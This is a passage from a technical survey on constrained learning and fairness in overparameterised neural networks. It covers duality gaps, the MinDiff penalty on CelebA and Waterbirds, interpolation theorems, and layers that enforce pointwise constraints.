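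It may also make the constraints harder to satisfy for a reason largely unrelated to the number of functions available. A network with the original inputs can ignore gender by giving that column zero weight. If the random map includes the gender and race columns, it blends them with everything else, so a network must discard other information to ignore them. Varying the number of hidden neurons while keeping the inputs fixed would distinguish these explanations. The tenfold fall is consistent with the theorem but does not show that a larger network trained on the same data would violate its constraints less.

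### What gradient training reaches in wide networks

Theorem 3.1 assumes that a minimiser of the Lagrangian is available. Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020) prove in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* that stochastic gradient descent gets close to such a minimiser if a two-layer ReLU network is wide enough.

The training method keeps the weights within a fixed distance D of their random starting values. In a very wide network, each neuron's weights then move so little that almost every neuron stays active on the same inputs as before training. The output is therefore almost linear in the weights. This makes a convex loss on the output nearly convex in the weights, so gradient descent approaches the global minimum.

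The error from treating the network as linear falls with the fourth root of the width, so halving that error takes 16 times as many neurons. Longer training reduces a separate term. The bound on the violation also contains a term proportional to D²/κ, where κ caps each multiplier. Neither width nor training time reduces this term. Raising κ does, but it also weakens the bound on the main loss.

The constraints in this theorem can limit proportions of yes-or-no decisions, which are not convex in the network's outputs. As in the method of Cotter and colleagues, training updates the weights using a stand-in for the constrained quantity and the multipliers using the true quantity. The stand-in here is convex and never smaller than the true quantity. The theorem bounds the main loss relative to that of the best network that satisfies the stand-in constraints. Chen and colleagues remark that this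 benchmark is at least as good as the best network that satisfies the original constraints. Their assumptions imply that it is at most as good, because any network that satisfies the stand-in constraints also satisfies the original ones.

Randomisation is still needed here, even when the network is very wide. The guarantee covers a network drawn at random from those visited during training, because a single network with the same properties may not exist. Width makes the network behave like a linear model, but training a linear model under a limit on yes-or-no decisions is still a nonconvex problem.

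Chen and colleagues also trained a network with 201 hidden neurons on COMPAS data for 6,172 defendants. They required equal recall for Black and white defendants. Recall here is the proportion of reoffenders who the classifier had predicted would reoffend. The table gives their results as percentages and the differences in percentage points.

| Predictor | Training recall, Black defendants | Training recall, white defendants | Training difference | Test difference | Test accuracy |
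|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 59.1 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 21.1 | 65.6 |
| Last network | 71.7 | 46.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 | 67.2 |
| Network with the lowest loss | 61.5 | 53.7 | 7.8 | 15.1 | 66.7 |
| Random draw from all saved networks | 49.9 | 52.0 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 63.4 |
| Random draw from two networks | 55.6 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 66.0 |

The last network had a larger difference in recall between the two groups than the network trained without a constraint. Recall for the two groups oscillated throughout training, as the algorithm corrected a difference in one direction and produced one in the other. Choosing at random between just two of the saved networks nearly equalised recall on the training data, and test accuracy was no lower than the unconstrained network's. A recall difference of 7.4 points remained on the test data.

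Chen and colleagues suggest that capacity partly explains why mixing works so well. An overparameterised network can represent many classifiers that are about equally accurate but make different errors. Some have higher recall for Black defendants and others for white defendants, and a mixture balances them. If so, greater capacity provides classifiers better suited to mixing, but it doesn't necessarily produce a single network with the right balance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a mixture conflicts with the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes.

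The two COMPAS experiments gave different results for the last model. The wider network did worse, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Elenter and colleagues constrained a smooth divergence that is convex in the outputs, as their theorem requires. Chen and colleagues required equal recall, which depends on yes-or-no decisions and so falls outside the theorem. They also capped each multiplier at 1, which may have been too low to enforce the constraint. The type of constraint is the most natural explanation because it determines whether the guarantee for individual models applies, but neither team varied it while holding the rest of the set-up fixed.

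### An algorithm that needs no extra capacity

The augmented Lagrangian changes the objective and leaves the model as it is. When A and B are the only models, the duality gap is 0.5. Suppose the multiplier is zero and we add a quadratic penalty of strength 3, which adds 1.5 times the square of a model's violation to its score. Model A now scores 1.5 and model B scores 1, so B is the minimiser. B is also the only feasible model, and its score equals the constrained optimum, so the gap closes without a third model.

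*AL-CoLe* proves this for constrained learning in general, with no condition on the model's richness. The proof assumes that the main loss is bounded below, that outputs vary continuously with the parameters, and that the parameters that are both nearly feasible and nearly optimal form a closed and bounded set. A ReLU network with unrestricted weights fails the last condition, because rescaling its neurons can make some weights arbitrarily large without changing the outputs. Capping the weights fixes this.

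By a second theorem, the constraint violations of the models that training returns fall to zero if the dual values converge to their maximum and the error in each minimisation falls to zero. If the multipliers also stay bounded, the main loss converges to the constrained optimum. Both results hold for the sequence of individual models, without averaging them or drawing one at random, so feasibility on the training data depends on optimisation and not on ν.

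Guaranteeing that the best multipliers are finite requires further conditions, and greater capacity can make one of them harder to meet. Under this condition, the Lagrangian must curve upward at the solution in every direction that leaves the active constraints unchanged. Networks with surplus parameters usually have directions in which neither the objective nor the constraints change, so the Lagrangian is flat along them. The inner step is also difficult because it requires near-exact minimisation of a nonconvex function. This minimisation may be easier for wide networks, but the proof for wide classifiers covers only the ordinary Lagrangian.

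*AL-CoLe* used COMPAS with the same kind of counterfactual constraints. It used the same settings for the ordinary and augmented Lagrangian methods, including the step size for the multipliers. Changing a defendant's recorded gender altered 7.6% of the last model's predictions with the ordinary Lagrangian and 1.5% with the augmented Lagrangian. The augmented Lagrangian also gave slightly higher test accuracy and smaller oscillations in the multipliers and constraint values.

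A random draw from the ordinary method's models did about as well as the last augmented model. The ordinary run had therefore produced a suitable mixture, but its last model represented that mixture poorly. The two methods shared settings that may not have been best for each, so a smaller step size might have narrowed the difference. Even so, changing the algorithm produced a fivefold improvement with no increase in capacity.

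### When every minimiser misses the constraint

Rahimi and colleagues show that when the losses are not convex in the outputs, the violation can persist even if a model class can approximate every function, although Theorem 3.1 might suggest otherwise. They study a space of smooth functions that can approximate any function in a much larger space arbitrarily closely, and prove that the duality gap is zero even for nonconvex losses.

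The argument replaces random mixing with splicing. Instead of flipping a coin to choose between A and B, a spliced model behaves like A on half of the inputs and like B on the rest. It is deterministic but has the same average loss and constraint value as the coin flip. This works if no single input has positive probability, so that the inputs can always be divided in the required proportions. Smooth functions can't jump at the boundary between the two parts as a spliced model does, but they can approximate the jump as closely as desired, so the optimal value is the same for them.

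Rahimi and colleagues use a separate measure, the closure–realisation gap, to assess whether a minimiser is feasible. The slopes of the dual function at the best multipliers give the constraint values that mixtures of minimisers can produce. The closure–realisation gap is the largest distance from any of these values to the nearest constraint value of a single minimiser.

On the curved frontier, the dual function has a slope of 0 at λ = 0.5, and the minimiser's constraint value is also 0. The closure–realisation gap is therefore zero, as it is whenever the dual function has no kink at its peak. With only A and B, the dual function has a kink at its peak, where its slope changes from 1 to −1. Mixtures of the two models can produce any constraint value from −1 to 1, but one model has a value of 1 and the other has −1, so the gap is 1.

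With enough data, the constraint violation falls below the closure–realisation gap plus any chosen tolerance. This also requires, roughly, that the minimisers found on samples converge to those of the whole population. When the gap is zero, training yields a single model that is as close to feasible and optimal as desired.

Rahimi and colleagues verify the conditions for a classifier that minimises the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, subject to a cap on the same error within a subgroup. At each input, the Lagrangian is an upward-curving quadratic in the predicted probability, so only one prediction minimises it. They also assume that the subgroup and the population overlap and that outcomes are never certain.

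They also construct a problem in which the closure–realisation gap is positive. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model outputs one number for each. At the best multiplier, 0.5, the Lagrangian is lowest when every output is either −0.5 or 0.5.

| Function | Loss | Constraint value | Minimises the Lagrangian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 everywhere | 0 | −0.25 | Yes |
| 0.5 everywhere | −0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
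| −0.5 on one half, 0.5 on the other | −0.125 | 0 | Yes, but it is not continuous |
| The same, with a steady climb across the middle 1% | About −0.124 | 0 | No |

The constrained optimum and the dual optimum are both −0.125, so the duality gap is zero. A smooth function can closely approximate the one in the last row, and this approximation is feasible and almost optimal. But its outputs pass through values between −0.5 and 0.5, where the Lagrangian is slightly higher, so exact minimisation returns one of the two constants instead. One constant violates the constraint by 0.25, and the other is feasible but has a loss 0.125 above the optimum. More data does not help, because the tie exists in the population.

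The example does not contradict Theorem 3.1, because its main loss is not convex in the output. As the output rises, the loss falls in two separate steps, which gives the Lagrangian two equally low points. With a strongly convex loss and convex constraints, the Lagrangian would have only one best output for each input, so there could be no tie. Even unlimited approximation power therefore does not guarantee feasibility without a suitable loss.

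Capacity still matters in the example because the result depends on how fast it grows with the data. The learner can use only functions whose norm, which penalises rapid changes, is within a limit that rises with the number of examples. Rahimi and colleagues chose a slow rise, which prevents the fitted functions from switching quickly between −0.5 and 0.5. They note that with a faster rise, a function trained on a sample could approximate the spliced function and bring the violation below 0.25, but they do not determine how fast the rise would have to be.

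## Bird and celebrity photographs: fairness penalties on models that memorise their data

Most of the guarantees so far either leave out sampling error or require a sample that grows with the model. But practitioners often train a network large enough to fit every example they have. On two collections of photographs, a widely available fairness penalty worked in small networks but did little in networks this large.

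### MinDiff on either side of the interpolation threshold

*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, by Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues, tests MinDiff, a penalty that comes with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. MinDiff is meant to equalise two groups' false negative rates, the share of each group's positive examples that the classifier misses. As a smooth substitute for these rates, it measures the distance between the two groups' distributions of outputs on positive examples. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus λ times that distance.

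The first dataset, Waterbirds, contains photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The task is to recognise waterbirds, and the background serves as the protected attribute. The second dataset, CelebA, contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. About 15% of the people are blond and 6% of those are men, so there are roughly 1,500 blond men among the 162,770 training photographs. Without a fairness penalty, networks fail to recognise blond hair far more often in men than in women.

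On Waterbirds, a fixed pretrained network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a random map expanded that list into m features. Training adjusted only a linear classifier on those features, so width means m, which ranged from 10 to 10,000. On CelebA, the team trained a whole 18-layer network and scaled the number of channels in every layer. Width there means the number of channels in the first block, which ranged from 1 to 64. Without the fairness penalty, the models began to fit all their training data at width 400 on Waterbirds and width 11 on CelebA. The team trained models of each width with the penalty weight λ set to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

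On Waterbirds, raising λ substantially reduced the gap in classifiers below width 400 and slightly lowered their accuracy. It had no effect in wider classifiers. The table shows the CelebA results in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Width | Fits all training data | Gap, λ = 0 | Gap, λ = 1.5 | Test error, λ = 0 | Test error, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
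| 7 | No | 47.4 | 43.1 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 13 | Yes | 42.8 | 43.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 | 41.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 55 | Yes | 44.1 | 41.9 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The contrast is less sharp here than on Waterbirds. At width 5, the penalty cut the gap by almost 12 points but still left a gap of 37. At width 9, which is still below the threshold, the best of the three weights cut the gap by only 4 points, and above the threshold no weight cut it by more than 3. The benefit shrinks as width increases, but no distinct drop is visible at width 11, given that some of the 95% intervals extend 6 points either way.

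Veldanda and colleagues also say that the overparameterised networks are always more accurate before any penalty, but the network of width 5 had the lowest test error in their CelebA table.

### Why the penalty switches off

The team tracked a small and a large CelebA network through training. Both started with a small gap, because an untrained network guesses at random. After about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, the large network fitted all its training data, so neither group had any errors and the training gap was zero. The distance that MinDiff penalises also vanished, because the network gave every blond person in the training set an output close to 1. This left the penalty with nothing to reduce. The small network kept making errors, so its penalty stayed active.

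MinDiff is a fixed penalty, but a dual method would have had the same problem. Suppose the user had capped the training gap at 10 points and run dual ascent. Once the network fits the data, the training gap is zero and the constraint value is −10 points, so every update lowers the multiplier until it reaches zero.

On the training sample alone, that run would fully meet the standards of the duality theorems. The constrained optimum and the dual optimum are both close to zero, so there is almost no duality gap, and the last network comfortably satisfies the constraint. The gap of more than 40 points on new photographs falls under the estimation error ζ.

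Demographic parity avoids this problem because it requires equal rates of positive predictions in each group, whatever the true labels. Suppose 24% of the women and 2% of the men in a training set are blond. A classifier with no errors predicts blond hair at those rates, a gap of 22 percentage points. The penalty therefore stays active even when the network fits the labels perfectly, and the network can reduce it only by giving up some accuracy.

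Results from Cotter and colleagues fit this account. They trained networks with 50 hidden neurons, deliberately larger than the tasks needed, under two kinds of constraint.

- **Income above $50,000.** The constraint was a form of demographic parity: each group's rate of positive predictions had to be at least 80% of the overall rate. Adding it cut the largest violation on test data from 0.075 to 0.011.
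- **Reoffending, on the COMPAS data.** The constraint compared predictions only among people who did reoffend, so it depended on errors. Without it, the network already came within 0.004 of satisfying it on the training data. Adding it cut the test violation only from 0.046 to 0.038.

The income dataset was also about eight times larger, which may account for some of the difference.

The same distinction helps to explain an apparent counterexample. *Equal Improvability* (2022) reports no overfitting of its fairness measure in a five-layer network with 200 neurons per layer, trained on German credit data. The measure compares the share of rejected applicants in each group who could gain acceptance with limited effort. It does not use the true labels, so a network cannot satisfy it just by fitting those labels. This makes the result weak evidence against the MinDiff finding.

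### What a large classifier memorises

The penalty stops working because training error is zero, but that doesn't explain why the network then does so badly on blond men. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) had already studied the same two datasets in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, and traced the problem to what large classifiers memorise.

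These experiments used a reweighted training loss, rather than a gap penalty, so that each combination of label and attribute, such as blond men, counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a test error of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower than the narrowest network's. On Waterbirds, a classifier with 90 random features had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%. No classifier that fitted the training data had a worst-group error below 42.4%.

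A classifier can recognise a waterbird by the bird, which is the core feature, or by the water behind it, which is a spurious one. Suppose the background matches the bird in 2,700 of 3,000 training photographs, and the birds are so hard to make out that a classifier that uses only the bird gets 480 photographs (16%) wrong. To reach zero training error, a classifier must memorise 300 photographs if it relies on the background and 480 if it relies on the bird.

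Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution that needs the least memorising, because each memorised example makes the weights larger and training tends towards small weights. In this example, that solution is to rely on the background. If the background matched in only half of the photographs, relying on it would mean memorising 1,500 exceptions, and training would favour relying on the bird. A small classifier cannot memorise hundreds of exceptions, and the reweighted loss penalises errors on the minority heavily, so the classifier has to rely on the bird in either case.

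Their simulations support this explanation. Increasing model size hurt performance on the worst group only when the majority group was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, the large models did better on the worst group than any small model.

If each constraint limits one group's average loss, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum of the groups' losses, and raising a multiplier raises that group's weight. When logistic regression is trained on data that a linear classifier can separate, it converges to the direction with the widest margin whatever positive weights the groups carry, so dual ascent cannot steer the final model by changing those weights.

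Discarding most of the majority examples does change the result, because it removes examples that a classifier relying on the core feature would have to memorise. An overparameterised network trained on only 3.4% of the CelebA training data, with all groups the same size, had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small network trained on all the data with reweighting had a worst-group error of 25.6% and almost the same average error. Widening the network reduced both average and worst-group error on the balanced data, so the harm in the earlier experiments required imbalanced groups as well as a large network.

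### A theorem about every interpolating method

Sagawa and colleagues' theory concerns the classifier with the widest margin, so it does not settle whether another method could fit all the data and avoid the spurious feature. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some settings no method can do both.

In their model, each example has a label y, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and features

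x = y(μ_c + θμ_s) + noise.

The core signal is a vector μ_c that is the same in every environment, and the spurious signal μ_s is at right angles to it. The number θ, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly and in which direction the spurious signal correlates with the label. The noise is Gaussian. Training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals or two demographic groups, with θ = 1 in the first and some other value θ₂ in the second. A linear classifier w predicts the sign of w·x without knowing which environment an example came from.

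A classifier's robust error is its error at the worst possible θ. In this model, equal false negative rates and several other fairness criteria reduce to the same condition, w·μ_s = 0.

The error at a given θ is below one half only if w·μ_c + θ(w·μ_s) is positive. If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, that sum is zero or negative at θ = −1, so the robust error is at least 1/2, no better than a coin flip. The proof establishes that any classifier that separates the training data with a margin relies on the spurious signal this heavily:

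1. The features have far more dimensions than there are examples, and the directions of the two signals are random. Any part of w that is not a combination of training examples is almost at right angles to both signals, so it barely affects predictions on new data.
2. The noise in different examples is also nearly at right angles. An example's margin therefore comes almost entirely from its own weight in the combination, so separating all the examples requires a substantial weight on each.
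3. Every example from the first environment contains the spurious signal at full strength, so their combined weight builds that signal into w.

Suppose the first environment supplies 800 examples and the second 100, θ₂ is 0, and μ_s is twice as long as μ_c. If all examples have equal weight, w·μ_c is proportional to 900 × 1 and w·μ_s to 800 × 4, so the classifier relies about 3.6 times as heavily on the spurious signal as on the core signal. A method that did not have to fit every example could ignore the 800 from the first environment and use the 100 from the second, which contain no spurious signal.

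The theorem covers any two sample sizes above 65, provided that θ₂ is not too far below zero. It states that there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which the following hold, each with probability at least 99%:

- Some classifier separates the training data with the required margin.
- Any classifier that a learning method returns with that margin has a robust error of at least 1/2.
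- A method that need not separate the data achieves a robust error below any chosen target.

In these settings, μ_c is a good interpolating classifier if the target error is small enough, because it separates the training data without using the spurious signal. But the sample does not contain enough information to distinguish μ_c from the many other classifiers that separate the data. The duality theorems rely on a class rich enough to contain a good feasible model. The class here is rich enough, but no interpolating method can reliably find that model.

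The successful method splits the data in half. On the first half, it computes a simple classifier for each environment by averaging yx over the examples, which gives roughly μ_c + μ_s and μ_c + θ₂μ_s. On the second half, it fits only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, the weights for adding these classifiers together. It requires positive examples to receive the same average score in both environments, which forces v₁ + θ₂v₂ to be close to zero and so cancels the spurious signal. If θ₂ is −0.5, for example, weights of 0.5 and 1 leave 1.5μ_c. The method cannot memorise thousands of examples by fitting two numbers, so a constraint that holds on the second half also holds approximately on new data.

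The theorem covers only linear classifiers on Gaussian data, and Wald and colleagues choose the remaining parameters so that the failure occurs. The spurious signal has to be sufficiently stronger than the core signal, and in their construction the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. They expect the result to extend to nonlinear classifiers but do not prove it. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for interpolating methods, but it does not imply that a given network will fail on a given dataset.

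They also repeated the Waterbirds experiment with λ = 5. MinDiff again reduced the gap in small classifiers but became ineffective from about 1,000 features, where interpolation began in their set-up. They then trained a classifier for each background and applied the penalty only to the two numbers that combined them. This cut the gap by an average of 20%, regardless of width. Both stages used the same data, so the improvement came from constraining a very small model, not from fresh examples.

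### Stopping a large network short of a perfect fit

If interpolation makes the fairness penalty ineffective, a large network might still benefit from the penalty as long as training never reaches a perfect fit. Veldanda and colleagues tested several ways to prevent a perfect fit, including weight decay, early stopping and flooding. Early stopping ends training once the validation loss starts to rise. Flooding sets a floor for the main loss and reverses that loss's gradient whenever the loss falls below the floor, which keeps the loss near the floor and above zero.

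MinDiff does not guarantee any particular gap. To compare the methods, the team gave the two groups different decision thresholds, chosen on validation data to minimise error while keeping the gap within 10 points. The table shows the resulting test error on CelebA in percent, with λ = 1.5 where MinDiff is used.

| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
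| MinDiff | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.001 | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.1 | 6.15 | 5.82 | 6.57 |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

The largest network, trained with flooding or early stopping, had a lower error than the smallest network trained with any method. Once the thresholds were adjusted, MinDiff on its own gave no benefit at any of these widths, including width 5, where it had reduced the gap the most.

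The table has no results for the regularisers without MinDiff, so some of the gain may come from regularisation alone. But the penalty seems to contribute too, because with early stopping at width 64, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the error from 5.45% to 4.70%.

No regulariser worked best in every setting. Flooding helped only slightly on Waterbirds, where early stopping and weight decay did better. On CelebA, the stronger weight decay improved the network of width 19 but made the network of width 64 worse. Early stopping at width 64 gave 4.70% when training stopped as the main validation loss rose, and 6.80% when it stopped as the total validation loss, including the penalty, rose. Smaller batches helped only near the interpolation threshold, because they raised the width at which networks began to fit all the data.

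Flooding improves the results of a network of width 64 without changing its number of parameters. This suggests that the harm comes from fitting every training example, and that parameter count matters mainly because it makes such a fit possible.

A more recent approach lets the model overfit and changes the constraint. *Correcting Overparameterization Effects in Fair Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) confirms that a constraint requiring equality between groups fails in overparameterised models. When memorisation hides a bias against one group, the paper proposes a constraint that favours that group on the training data, so that the bias and the correction cancel out on new data.

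Overcompensation could also keep a constraint active. If the constraint requires the average score of blond men to exceed that of blond women by a set amount, a network that gives every blond person a score of 1 no longer satisfies it.

Choosing the right amount of correction is hard. The analysis expresses a model's prediction as a weighted sum over its training examples and proposes that the correction is right when these weights have the same average in each group. It also gives a way to estimate the range containing the right amount. The results are asymptotic, meaning they are exact only in the limit of very large models and samples, but they closely match the behaviour of moderately large models.

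### Setting the multipliers on separate data

Before the MinDiff experiments, Cotter and colleagues had proposed a remedy that updates the multipliers on data not used to fit the model's parameters. On COMPAS, it cut the largest test violation from 0.038 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 35.3% to 37.8%. On the income data, the violation fell from 0.011 to 0.005 and the error rate rose from 15.6% to 16.9%. The error rose partly because the parameters were fitted to only half of the data. In a task that matched business records, the method made almost no difference. In simulations of networks with 5, 10 and 100 hidden neurons, it helped the largest networks most.

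The appeal for large models is a bound that does not depend on their size. For m constraints with losses between 0 and 1, and n validation examples, the violation on validation data differs from the violation on new data by less than

√[(m ln(10/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / 2n]

with probability 1 − δ, where ε is the accuracy to which the algorithm solves the problem. With one constraint, 10,000 examples, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.023 for a network of any size.

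Small groups remain a problem because their error rates are hard to measure precisely. Ten thousand CelebA photographs include only about 90 blond men, so a measured error rate of 40% for that group would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

The bound also guarantees only that the two violations are close to each other. For both to be small, the theorem requires the training losses to generalise to within the slack in the constraints, and whether they do depends on the network's complexity.

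With MinDiff, if a network has memorised its training set, the gap on validation data stays large, so the multiplier rises. But the penalty it multiplies is computed on the training set and is already zero, so even a very large multiplier has no effect. For separate data to help with this kind of penalty, training would also need another change, such as early stopping or a constraint on only a small part of the model.

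Last-layer retraining freezes a trained network and refits only the final layer on a limited set of new examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) shows that weighting the loss by class still works here, because the final layer often cannot separate the new examples. The right weights must account for how large the layer is relative to the amount of data.

A constraint can also be part of the network. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026), the final layer replaces each batch of predictions with the closest set that satisfies the constraint. One experiment used a network with 15 hidden layers and allowed the average predictions for two groups to differ by at most 0.05. The layer enforces this limit on any batch for which the group memberships are known, whatever the earlier layers have memorised. It also gave more accurate predictions than Lagrangian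 training. But the limit applies to average predictions, so the groups' error rates can still differ.

### Where greater size helps a minority

Making a model larger does not always make it less accurate on minority groups. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analyse regression for two groups whose inputs have the same distribution but relate differently to the outcome. Like the Waterbirds classifiers, their model fits a linear combination of random features. Once the model has more features than examples, adding more features reduces the minority's error or leaves it unchanged, for every group proportion they examined.

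They also summarise experiments by Pham and colleagues (2021). In every setting, larger networks either improved the worst group's results or made them no worse. This is compatible with the findings of Sagawa and colleagues, who saw larger models harm the worst group when they reweighted the groups. Without reweighting, their worst-group error was high at every size. Greater size can therefore remove the benefit of a method that protects a minority, even when greater size does no harm in ordinary training.

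The theory has exceptions in settings close to the photograph experiments. In classification with random features, greater size helps the minority if the two groups' coefficient vectors form an acute angle, meaning that features tend to predict the label in the same direction in both groups. It harms the minority if the angle is obtuse. In plain linear regression with little noise, overparameterisation also increases the minority's error. Maity and colleagues do not analyse fairness constraints, and they warn against treating size as a remedy because balancing the groups by discarding data is far more effective.

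*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent theory of how the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity changes with model size. The theory describes the lowest cross-entropy that a model can achieve at each fairness gap. It is meant to help people bringing discrimination claims in the United States, who may have to show that a fairer model with similar performance was available. A claimant can train as few as seven small models and extrapolate to the size of the disputed one.

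They derive an upper bound on this lowest loss of the form B + h(gap). The function h depends only on the population, while B falls as model size or the amount of data grows. Under this bound, a larger model has a lower loss at every gap, but reducing the gap raises the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. For example, if reducing the gap from 0.20 to 0.05 adds 0.03 to the loss of a small model, it also adds 0.03 to the loss of a large one.

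The derivation assumes that the best models at every gap exceed the ideal classifier's loss by the same amount, and that their average predictions deviate from the ideal equally in both groups. A model that has memorised a small group may not meet the second condition. The formula held in simulations by Cen and colleagues even when some of the assumptions failed, but the data were synthetic. The formula also applies only to demographic parity, which a model cannot satisfy just by memorising its labels.

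## Requirements that must hold at every input

A fairness gap is a difference between averages, so errors on some inputs can offset errors on others. Many other requirements must hold at every input. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds, and its three outputs should be probabilities. If the outputs sum to 0.8 on half the photographs and 1.2 on the rest, the average sum is 1, but no photograph receives valid probabilities. A pointwise constraint applies to each input separately, so it rules this network out.

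*Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a preprint from July 2026, proves that under certain conditions almost no network that fits its training data satisfies an exact equality at every input. High-capacity models can still closely approximate a function that does, such as one whose outputs always sum to one.

### The identity theorem, used twice

The result concerns networks with more parameters than training values to fit. If such a network is expressive enough, the parameter settings that fit the data perfectly form a surface. According to *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), the dimension of this surface is the number of parameters minus the number of values. With 10,000 parameters and 1,000 photographs with three labels each, the surface has 7,000 dimensions. By the theorem, the networks that satisfy the equality everywhere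 have measure zero on this surface, just as a line has no area in a plane.

The activation functions must be real-analytic, meaning they equal a convergent power series near every point. Tanh, GELU and Swish qualify. The identity theorem implies that a real-analytic function on a connected region is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The sine function, for example, is zero only at isolated points.

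The proof applies this theorem to the excess, which in the running example is the sum of the outputs minus one.

1. Fix the parameters and vary the input. The excess is zero either at every input or at almost none, so a network cannot satisfy the equality on just part of the input space.
2. Fix one new input and vary the parameters over the surface of perfect fits. A network with enough parameters can fit the training data and also give outputs at the new input that sum to, say, 1.2. The excess there is not zero for every perfect fit, so it is zero for almost none. Any network that satisfies the equality everywhere belongs to this negligible set.

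Almost every perfect fit therefore violates the equality at almost every input, even though its outputs sum to exactly one on the training photographs.

The second step requires the surface to be connected, which the preprint assumes. If the surface had several separate pieces, the equality could hold throughout one of them. Other researchers have constructed datasets for which the set of perfect fits is disconnected, but experiments suggest that the surface is usually connected for large networks.

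### When outputs sum to one without softmax

The proof also assumes that the conditions for fitting the training values are independent of one another. This holds for almost every set of labels, but it can fail for labels that sum to one.

Suppose the network's last hidden layer has 1,000 neurons, its output layer is linear, and there are 50,000 training photographs. Each output is a weighted sum of the 1,000 activations plus a constant, so the excess (the sum of the outputs minus one) has the same form, with only 1,001 coefficients. A perfect fit makes the excess zero on all 50,000 photographs. Every coefficient must then be zero, unless some weighted sum of the activations is constant across the training set. If every coefficient is zero, the outputs sum to one at every input, although nothing in the architecture requires it.

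Extra width in the last hidden layer can remove an exact guarantee that a narrower network gets from fitting the data. With 100,000 neurons in that layer, many choices of coefficients make the excess zero on the training photographs but not elsewhere. The guarantee covers only linear equalities, so it would not apply to a requirement that the squares of the outputs sum to one.

The preprint also concludes that gradient descent almost surely ends at a network that violates the equality. Its argument holds for any finite number of steps, but for the limit it only cites a standard framework. The limit needs its own proof because gradient descent can converge to a set of measure zero. The preprint itself assumes that gradient descent converges to the perfect fits, which have measure zero among all parameter settings.

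### Tolerances and inequalities

The theorem leaves open the possibility that many perfect fits keep the sum between 0.99 and 1.01 at every input, just as a line has no area but the strip within 0.01 of it does. A network whose outputs always sum to 1.0001 violates the equality at every input, but few users would notice the error.

Unlike an equality, an inequality can hold by some margin. If a network satisfies an inequality by some margin throughout a closed and bounded set of inputs, so does every network with sufficiently similar parameters. The networks that satisfy the inequality therefore have positive measure in parameter space, though training may still miss them.

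The theorem also excludes ReLU networks, and the preprint leaves that case open. The identity theorem does not apply to them because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative input without being zero everywhere. The preprint also leaves out requirements that link different inputs, such as a rule that a higher income must never lower a credit score.

The theorem covers networks trained only to fit labelled data. Training could also penalise violations at other inputs, which might make those violations very small. An exact equality at finitely many chosen inputs is much easier to achieve. *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) proves that networks with one hidden layer can take prescribed values at finitely many points and still approximate any continuous function that takes those values.

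### Building the requirement into the network

Softmax avoids the problem by exponentiating the three raw outputs and dividing each exponential by their sum, so the results add up to one whatever the parameters are. The second step of the proof fails because no parameters violate the equality.

Another option is to move the raw outputs to the nearest point that satisfies the requirement. If the outputs must sum to 1 and the raw values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. *CAffNet* (2026) does this for linear inequalities whose coefficients can depend on the input. It changes an output only if that output breaks an inequality. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear constraints by repeatedly correcting the output using a linear approximation to them. Under regularity conditions, this brings the violation below any chosen tolerance.

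These layers need not reduce what a network can represent. *CAffNet* remains a universal approximator, as do the networks in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees* (Min and Azizan, 2024). Since the requirement holds at any network size, capacity then affects only accuracy.

Exceptions can arise when the approximation must also match a function's derivatives. *Constrained Neural Parameterization for Optimization in Function Spaces* (2026) warns that a class that can approximate every function may not be able to approximate every permitted function while staying within the constraint. Training can also suffer, and *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that convergence is less well understood when the layer greatly changes the network's output.

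An enforcement layer also has to be able to check the requirement when the network is in use, as it can when three numbers must sum to one. It can't check whether the loss on a photograph is below a limit, because that loss depends on the unknown true label, so the network has to learn to meet this kind of requirement.

### Limits that hold for most new inputs

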